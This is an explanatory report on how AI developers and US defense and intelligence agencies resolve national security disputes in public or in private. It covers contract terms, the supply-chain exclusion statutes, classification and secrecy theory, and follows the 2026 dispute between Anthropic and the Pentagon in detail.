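# Public and private resolution of national security disputes between AI developers and government

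## Why AI developers and security agencies depend on each other, and what they disagree about

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which deal with the US armed forces and intelligence services. The companies and the agencies disagree about what the military may do with a model, when a company may release one, which research findings it may publish, and how early officials may examine a new system. They settle some of these disagreements privately and fight others in the press and the courts. Whether they resolve a dispute privately or publicly matters to legislators and voters, who cannot judge an agreement they never hear of, and to the parties themselves, who usually have to keep working together afterwards. Most recorded cases are American.

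### What each side gets from the other

The fullest public account of such a relationship comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought in March 2026 against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Claude is a large language model, which learns patterns from huge quantities of text and can then write, analyze documents or, with access to other software, carry out tasks on its own. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists intelligence analysis,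 operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses.

The Pentagon soon had other suppliers besides Anthropic. In July 2025 four American developers signed contracts with it worth up to $200 million each, and by May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them. An agency can therefore replace one developer with another, but it cannot replace all of them, because no US agency is known to train comparable models of its own.

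Agencies also want early warning of new AI capabilities, and developers are the first to learn what a new model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit software flaws, and at first gave it to only about 50 partners. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for more systematic testing. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center announced agreements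 with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's staff examine models before and after release under agreements with developers, and by May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers cannot see how much a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests. Experts from other agencies take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. CAISI cannot forbid a release. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and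 OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

Developers get money in return, but help with security may be worth more to them. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was to run for two years, with a ceiling that averaged $100 million a year. That is less than one percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026, and by May that figure had passed $47 billion. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, directs defense and intelligence chiefs to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. A developer that fears a foreign state will steal its models has good reason to want what the agencies know about such attempts.

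AI developers also benefit from the government's goodwill, though it is harder to put a dollar value on. The government writes export rules as well as buying models, and thousands of military contractors watch how it treats a supplier. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in February 2026, some defense contractors reportedly stopped using Claude, while others waited to see how the dispute would end.

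### Classified information and clearances

Classified information is material that the government has decided to protect from disclosure for national security reasons, under an executive order, statute or regulation. The U.S. Code also includes certain nuclear data in the definition. The three levels of classification are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To see classified material, a person needs a work-related reason and a security clearance at the right level, which is granted after a background investigation.

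Companies also need a clearance to support classified projects. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. At the time, Anthropic's contract terms already contained the limits that the Pentagon later objected to.

Employees with security clearances may not repeat the classified information they learn, even to uncleared colleagues or directors of their own company, so a developer that objects to something in a classified operation cannot show the public its evidence. It has more freedom to disclose its own research. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 limited classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A finding that a company makes by itself on its own computers generally falls outside that limit, so officials who want it kept quiet will usually have to ask the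 company.

### Four kinds of dispute

The disagreements fall into four kinds, according to what the parties want to control:

- Terms of use. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.
- Release of a model. On June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
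- Publication of a finding. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, as The New York Times reported in December 2026.
- Government access. In May 2026 President Trump put off signing an order on official review of unreleased models, reportedly after calls from industry leaders.

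Disputes over terms of use concern a developer's usage policy, the contract terms that state what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the Pentagon wanted no limits set by the developer. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This provision, usually called the "all lawful uses" clause, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits and prevents the developer from adding prohibitions of its own.

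The argument for the clause is that elected officials and Congress decide what the military may do, and a supplier should not add its own restrictions to the law. Anthropic replied that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous missions reliably. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but whether a model is reliable enough to run a weapon is a technical matter, on which its maker may well know more than the buyer. On surveillance, however, the company was asking for a limit that Congress had not enacted.

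A dispute over a model's release can affect even customers the government has not restricted. The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer until the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30.

Officials can also disagree among themselves about publication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Senator Budd urged two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Such a pause leaves the public more dependent on what developers choose to disclose about their own products.

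On June 2, 2026, the president signed an order setting rules for the government's early access to AI models. It was a narrower version of one he had put off, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Officials settled the details of the tests in August, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News'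 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the developers had agreed to.

### What the government can do

The simplest step is to end a contract or not renew it, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, interprets this as aimed at developers that repeatedly limit government use.

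The government can also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them first. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea within days and decided instead to exclude Anthropic as a security risk. That decision contradicted the premise of the earlier threat, which was that Anthropic was indispensable. Because no order under the Act followed, it remains unclear whether the Act applies to the terms on which a developer sells a model.

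Export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026, can stop a release that has nothing to do with a government contract. Classifying information can bar anyone with a clearance from discussing it publicly. Officials can also just ask a company to do what they want. A request needs no legal basis and leaves little record, but a company that depends on the government for contracts, clearances and permissions may not feel free to decline. Lawyers often call a request that carries this kind of pressure jawboning.

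### The two exclusion statutes

Two federal statutes let officials exclude a supplier whose products might allow someone to sabotage or spy on government systems. A formal finding under either statute is called a supply-chain risk designation. Until 2026, the government had used this designation only for companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

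Congress wrote the older rule, 10 U.S.C. 3252, for the military. Only the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it, and only to protect national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons. The risk must come from an "adversary." The secretary has to consult procurement or other relevant officials, find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. Until December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence assessment of the risk. Congress removed that step from the statute, but Pentagon regulations still call for the assessment.

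The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and is much broader. The head of any executive agency can use it, it applies to nearly all information technology, including cloud services, and it covers threats from "any person." But the agency must normally tell the supplier that it is considering an exclusion and give the company 30 days to respond.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
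| Who can act | Secretary of defense and the three service secretaries | Head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems and technology bought for them | Nearly all information technology an agency buys |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Yes, with 30 days to answer; an agency can delay it in an urgent case |
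| Court | No special court; no review of the action if the secretary limits disclosure of the reasons | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. only, within 60 days |
| Later checks | None in the text | Yearly review by the agency; the power lapses at the end of 2033 |

Both laws concern government purchasing. They let an agency reject a supplier, or tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on the work in question. Neither law mentions a contractor's unrelated private business.

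Sections 3252 and 4713 treat secrecy differently, which affects whether a dispute stays private. Section 3252 lets the secretary limit disclosure of the basis for an exclusion if he finds that disclosing it is riskier than withholding it. Doing so also shields the exclusion from bid protests and federal court review. Under section 4713, the early notice stays confidential until the agency decides, which gives the two sides about a month to argue in private. The company can then go to court, but by statute only the judges see any classified evidence, so the company has to respond without seeing it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under both statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. By the end of September 2026, it had won in one and lost in the other.

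### What a developer can do

A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can still refuse terms. Afterwards it has little direct control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. The customer promises to follow the usage policy, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce that promise. But a deployed model also stays as it is, so an agency that wants a better one must return for the next generation, and the developer can negotiate again each time.

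Withdrawing mid-contract is difficult. The standard disputes clause obliges a defense contractor to keep working while a claim is pending, as Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for lawyers who advise military contractors. Officials also keep reports on each contractor's performance and consult them when awarding new work. Google faced this problem over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018, more than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel its part. Management declined but later chose not to seek follow-on contracts, and Google continued to win other defense and intelligence work. NSPM-11 makes withdrawal harder still because it bars suppliers from disabling systems that the military relies on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

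A company can also sue, arguing that the government exceeded the limits of a purchasing statute or violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech. A lawsuit tends to make the private stage of a dispute public. The record in Anthropic's case contains three months of emails in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language.

Congress offers a less public way to resolve a dispute. Its armed services and intelligence committees can hear classified evidence, question officials and change the law. A developer can approach them without telling the press, but it cannot make them act.

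Finally, a developer can speak publicly, as Anthropic did on February 26, 2026, when Amodei announced that the company would not accept the Pentagon's terms. A public statement does not require a court or a committee, and it reaches customers, employees and voters on the same day. The company must leave out classified material and anything it has promised to keep confidential.

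## What makes a dispute public or private

A dispute can be partly public and partly private. On February 26, 2026, anyone could read why Amodei had rejected the Pentagon's terms, but the emails in which he and Michael had traded draft clauses became public only on June 30, in court documents. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) presented them to readers two days later. Describing a dispute properly therefore requires saying what outsiders learned, which outsiders learned it, when they learned it, and who decided that they should.

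### Four dimensions of disclosure

The existence of a dispute, each side's demands, its reasons, the evidence for them, and the final terms can each become public without the rest. For example, a developer and an agency may announce an agreement but keep the contract secret, so the public can't see the wording that determines what the military can do. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) treats transparency as a matter of degree, with tradeoffs, but argues that citizens can demand maximum transparency about what the law requires people to do. A contract is not a law, but a clause on permitted uses is more like a rule than an operational detail, which is some reason to press for disclosure of the final terms even where the evidence has to stay secret.

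The audience may be cleared overseers, the developer's employees, its rivals, or everyone. Cleared overseers are legislators, inspectors, judges or outside experts who can see classified material and question those who act on it. A disclosure to employees can quickly become a disclosure to everyone. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting that employees did not get to weigh in on military operations, and CNBC soon quoted from a partial transcript, as Techdirt recounts. Rivals have a narrower interest because a company about to negotiate with the Pentagon would want to know which limits the Pentagon has already refused to grant another company.

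Disclosure can come immediately, later or never. It has the most effect while a decision is still open, because outsiders can object before anyone acts on it. The emails came out too late to affect the negotiation they record, but people following the lawsuits could still compare them with what each side had told the press.

Finally, both parties, one of them, a leaker or a court may decide to disclose a dispute, and whoever decides usually also chooses what to reveal. Two parties writing together have good reason to leave out what embarrasses them both, and a party speaking alone will leave out what hurts its own case. A judge has less of a stake but considers only what the litigation requires. A company that sues therefore takes a risk, because it gives up some of its control over what comes out afterwards.

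### Confidentiality, classification and gag orders

A party may keep quiet about a dispute because it promised to, because the government has classified the information, or because the law forbids it to mention a government demand. These restrictions bind different people and end in different ways, though people often confuse them.

Confidentiality rests on a promise, made in a contract or an informal understanding, and the parties can release each other from it. A company can also choose to say nothing. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery after close consultation with the government about what to disclose. They cited no legal order requiring them to withhold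 this information.

Officials decide what to classify, and classification applies to the information itself. "Confidential" with a capital letter is the lowest classification level, but a confidential meeting may involve no classified information. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a leak does not declassify information, so a cleared employee who reads the leaked information in a newspaper still may not confirm it. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment. Someone with authorized access who thinks they have done so can challenge the decision before an impartial official or panel, which amounts to a private dispute about secrecy.

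The order also complicates matters for a developer that works for the government. A contractor that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A company's independent findings are generally exempt from classification, but the government may be able to classify an official's request to keep a finding quiet, because the government produced the request. A developer could then be allowed to publish its result without being allowed to reveal that officials had asked it not to.

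A gag order is a legal ban on revealing a government demand or the dispute about it. The best-known American example accompanies the national security letter, a written demand, similar to a subpoena, that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and some other agencies use to obtain customer records. Under the U.S. Code, a communications company that receives such a letter may not tell anyone that the FBI has asked for the records. The ban applies if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security or do certain other harm, and the company is told that it can ask a court to review the ban. Congress later allowed recipients to publish the extent to which they have had to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. Courts can also lift the ban entirely, and EPIC's *National Security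 Letters* describes the first time a federal court did so, for an internet provider.

This ban covers demands for records. It would not apply to a request to pause research or change a contract, so a developer that stays silent about such a request must have another reason.

### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret shallow if outsiders know it exists and deep if they don't suspect it does. The terms come from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who gives the example of a boss holding a closed-door meeting about an employee's work. The secret is shallow if the employee knows about the meeting but not what anyone said there, and deep if she has no idea the meeting happened. She can respond to the shallow secret by asking questions, complaining or looking for another job, but however vigilant she is, she can't protect herself against the deep one.

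Scheppele had two people in mind, one who keeps a secret and one from whom it is kept. A government contains thousands of people with different jobs and loyalties, so Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know that officials are hiding something, how varied those people are, how much they know, and how soon they find out. A secret is deepest when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, who therefore cannot check what the group does with it. It is shallowest when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something relevant and can roughly guess what.

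The variety of the people who know a secret can matter more than their number. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the expected outcome may change dramatically, because their main duty is to enforce the law and they are likely to object. Telling more intelligence officers with the same training and habits of secrecy would make less difference.

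Disclosing a dispute to an overseer is different from making it public. Pozen would generally find a secret less objectionable if a wide range of officials knew it on the public's behalf than if a few like-minded officials kept it to themselves, even though the public would be unaware of it in both cases. But customers, employees and voters who might have acted on the information still can't, and disclosure to an overseer produces accountability only if the overseer can question people and impose consequences.

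Pozen was writing about state secrets, and he expected few private parties to know about them. In an AI dispute, the developer necessarily knows, and its interests differ from the agency's. The dispute is therefore a shallower secret from the start than a program that one office runs alone, because an unhappy developer can go to Congress. This advantage disappears when the developer also wants silence, for example because its customers would object if they learned it had given in.

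The depth of a secret also limits the remedies. A request under the Freedom of Information Act must describe the records it seeks, and a plaintiff needs something to complain about, so neither requests nor lawsuits are much use against a secret that nobody suspects. Shallow secrets can also do serious harm. People may know that a document exists without ever getting to read it, and Condon, in the *Washington University Law Review*, draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct.

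The hardest part of applying the distinction between deep and shallow secrets is deciding how broadly to describe the secret. Pozen calls this the problem of specification and illustrates it with the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, everyone assumed that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was developing a nuclear one. The program was a shallow secret if described as weapons development, but a deep one if described as nuclear weapons development.

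Government testing of AI models raises the same difficulty. Readers of the June 2026 executive order knew that the NSA would test models and that developers would not need a license. In December, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several. The NSA's testing was a shallow secret at most. If VandeHei is right, the government was also turning models back, which was a much deeper secret because the published rules gave people little reason to suspect it.

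### Five hypothetical cases

The cases in the table are invented, and each strains the ordinary meaning of "public" or "private" in a different place.

| Case | What comes out | To whom | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency briefs a congressional committee about a dispute with a developer, and tells the public nothing | Positions, reasons and evidence | Cleared overseers | During the dispute | The agency |
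| An official briefs reporters anonymously during confidential talks | That a dispute exists, and one side's version of it | Everyone | During the talks | One party or a leaker |
| A developer and an agency issue a joint statement that omits the agency's request | The outcome and some of the reasons | Everyone | After they agree; the request perhaps never | Both parties |
| A developer sues in open court over a secret contract | Positions, reasons and some of the evidence | Everyone, but the contract only to the court and the parties | From the day it files | The developer, then the court |
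| A developer quietly rewrites its published usage policy after an official's phone call | The final terms | Anyone who rereads the policy | The new text at once; the call perhaps never | The developer |

The lawsuit is the easiest to classify. The dispute is public, and the contract is a shallow secret, since everyone knows that it exists and what it is generally about. Courts are used to cases that mix public and secret material. *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) describes one challenge to a national security letter's gag order. The judge heard the government in a closed session without the other side and kept the gag order in place, but granted the recipient an unclassified, redacted summary of the government's declaration.

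The committee briefing is private, though it sits near the middle of Pozen's scale, where he puts programs that the executive discloses to another branch but not to the public. How much it achieves depends on whether legislators hear from the developer as well as the agency, and whether they are briefed before the contract is signed, when they can do more.

The anonymous briefing is hard to classify because outsiders cannot tell whether the official is carrying out the agency's plan or defying it. In a later article, *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen suggested that leaks of classified information persist largely because senior officials choose not to enforce the rules strictly and benefit from the result. Sagar (2013) disagreed, and attributed the lax enforcement to legal, technological and political constraints that outsiders easily underestimate. If Pozen is right, a good share of what looks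 like leaking is closer to disclosure by one party. Either way, readers now know that there is a dispute and have heard the account of an official they cannot question, and the developer must either break its promise of confidentiality or leave that account unanswered.

The joint statement discloses the cooperation but not the request. Readers who have just been given an official explanation have less reason to look for another, so such a statement can make a secret harder to discover without saying anything false. The cryptography announcement of December 5 comes close to the hypothetical case, although two companies issued it and no agency signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged consulting the government but did not mention a request to pause research. The White House circulated their statement on social media. The next day, VandeHei reported that the administration had made such a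 request, in private conversations that had been going on since the summer.

The phone call is the hardest case because everything the developer decided is public, and anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. But companies revise their policies for many reasons, and nothing in the new text shows that an official was involved. A reporter who asked about the change might be told it was routine. A request for government records would probably fail, since a call need not leave any. Perhaps two people know what happened, and neither has much reason to talk. By Pozen's measures, the secret behind this published change is deeper than the one behind the closed briefing, even though the public learns nothing from the briefing.

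## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated privately from autumn 2025 until early March 2026, and from January they also argued in public. Each side's statements to the press often didn't match what it told the other side. Most of the evidence about the private talks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. That evidence includes emails, in a record the government compiled, and sworn statements from people on both sides.

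| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to drop all usage limits | |
| December 4 | Amodei and Michael begin trading emails and draft terms | |
| January 2026 | Michael rejects Anthropic's proposed limits | Hegseth's memorandum, Amodei's essay, first reports from anonymous sources |
| February 12 | | Amodei speaks to The New York Times |
| February 24 | Hegseth sets a deadline and makes two threats | Reporters learn of the deadline the same day |
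| February 26 | Amodei objects to the latest draft | Amodei rejects the terms; Michael calls him a liar |
| February 27 | Michael reportedly offers a deal by phone | The president and Hegseth announce Anthropic's exclusion |
| March 2–3 | Michael writes the justification; Hegseth signs the designation | |
| March 4 | Michael writes that the two sides are "very close" | The Information publishes Amodei's memo to his staff |
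| March 5–6 | | The Pentagon announces the designation; Michael denies that talks are under way |

### Emails and draft terms

The disagreement began when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic at that point to remove every usage restriction and accept the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

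A conversation in early December seems to have done lasting damage. It concerned a hypothetical attack in which hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and an Anthropic model could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The two sides have given starkly different accounts of the discussion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

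Michael's sworn account is less dramatic and does not establish what Amodei said about missiles. In a March 24 declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. His objection to the procedure was fair, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But Anthropic was offering a way to get exceptions to its own ban, and the district court found no evidence that it had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

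The emails stayed polite, though Michael's became blunter. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes him writing in January, after weeks without contact, that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV." Amodei repeated his two limits. On January 15 he set out Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail. He said they came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He worried, among other things, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

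Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and said the Pentagon could not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. He offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" before they parted ways. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

They were still exchanging drafts in mid-February. In a February 15 email, reproduced in part in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei suggested that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in the legal language.

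### The argument in the press

Hegseth's January 9 memorandum put the "any lawful use" provision under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." That month, he said publicly that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" and announced that GenAI.mil would add Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Amodei published a long essay the same month. Part of it dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies." On February 12 he discussed the same subjects with The New York Times.

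News reports in January and February connected these general positions to a specific negotiation and described what each side wanted. They attributed the information to "people familiar with the matter," who could have been at the Pentagon or at Anthropic. They also quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars," and presented the remark as a reference to Anthropic. Amodei and Michael both complained by email about the "noise," and Amodei objected to what senior officials were saying publicly. So each man was negotiating with someone whose organization was, or might have been, briefing reporters.

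Relations between Anthropic and the administration were poor before the dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favor. Even if Anthropic had kept quiet about the contract, it would still have faced officials who disliked it for other reasons.

### The meeting of February 24

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth at the end of February. Hegseth brought his deputy, his chief spokesman, the under secretary for acquisition, the department's top lawyer and Michael, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Heck later described the conversation under oath, and the government did not dispute her description.

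Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto. He said nothing about Claude being insecure or open to sabotage. His remark about other suppliers was truer of unclassified than classified work. xAI had won approval for classified settings only that week, and in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only model of its class on the Pentagon's classified systems.

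Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Using the act would treat the company as indispensable, whereas the supply-chain designation would treat it as a danger.

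Axios reported the deadline that Tuesday, less than a day after the meeting. A person who was not authorized to speak told the Associated Press, in a story PBS News carried, that the tone had been cordial but that Amodei had not changed his position. In a statement that did not mention the threats, Anthropic's spokesperson said that Amodei had thanked Hegseth for his service and that the two sides had continued "good-faith conversations."

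### The deadline

The Pentagon sent new contract language on the night of February 25. The next day, Anthropic said publicly that the new language had made "virtually no progress" on the two bans and that its legal wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). The company added that it was still willing to negotiate. Amodei made the same complaint more mildly in an email to Michael, writing that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines."

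Both sides published their positions that Thursday. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, posted first, writing that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei said in a statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Michael replied on X, calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accusing him of wanting to control the military personally, according to Fortune (2026).

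Michael also told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing," according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little beyond existing rules, and his objection was to a company writing them. Amodei disagreed, telling Michael by email that US law does permit some domestic surveillance, which is why a promise to obey the law didn't reassure him. The example that mattered most in the last days of the talks was the purchase of personal data from commercial brokers.

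At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He said that no company that did business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

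While Hegseth was posting, Michael was reportedly on the phone offering Anthropic a deal. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location records, web browsing and financial information bought from brokers. This account fits what Amodei told his staff the same day, and Michael's later email confirms that bulk data was the last point in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet told the company directly where the negotiations stood.

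### Michael's memorandum

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons after it had announced its decision. The main document is a four-page memorandum by Michael dated March 2, and Hegseth relied on it in his formal determination the next day. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The Pentagon, he wrote, would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party."

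In his memorandum, Michael explained how a difficult negotiation had become a national security threat. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an approval role in operations. In the final weeks, he wrote, the company had used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He also complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he cited its chief executive's public statements as grounds for distrust. He added that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations.

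The last charge rests on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Michael said in a later declaration that the executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation. Michael did not say that Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The memorandum is valuable evidence because it gives the government's reasons in its own words, and those reasons include the company's press statements. The technical case is much weaker, since the government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The rest of the case was a judgment about whether officials could trust the company, based partly on what it had told reporters.

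### "Very close here"

On the morning of March 4, one day after Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic, Michael sent Amodei another draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He had withdrawn his edit to the section on bulk collection of data, which largely restored Anthropic's wording from the night before. He asked for one more change, that the contract allow certain uses "in accordance with" the law, where Anthropic had written "only as permitted under" it. Anthropic's phrase can be read to require that the law expressly allow a use, while the Pentagon's seems to require only that the use break no law, so this small change in wording affected the issue the parties had been arguing about.

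Anthropic received Hegseth's letter designating it on the same day that Michael said he was running out of time. Michael later argued that continued talks did not undermine the designation, because the department could withdraw or narrow it if Anthropic gave it reason to. That explanation is coherent if the designation was a bargaining tool, but it is harder to reconcile with his memorandum of two days earlier, which called the risk unacceptable.

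Also on March 4, apparently within minutes of Michael's email, the news site The Information published Amodei's memo. Amodei had sent it to employees on February 27, after the exclusion and as OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. According to The Decoder, he called the safeguards in that contract "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies," and wrote that OpenAI's Sam Altman was making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic by "undercutting our public support."

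Amodei also gave political reasons for the exclusion, writing that Anthropic had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise" (quoted in techyes, *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*, 2026). He added that late in the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data." He said that phrase exactly matched the use that worried Anthropic most.

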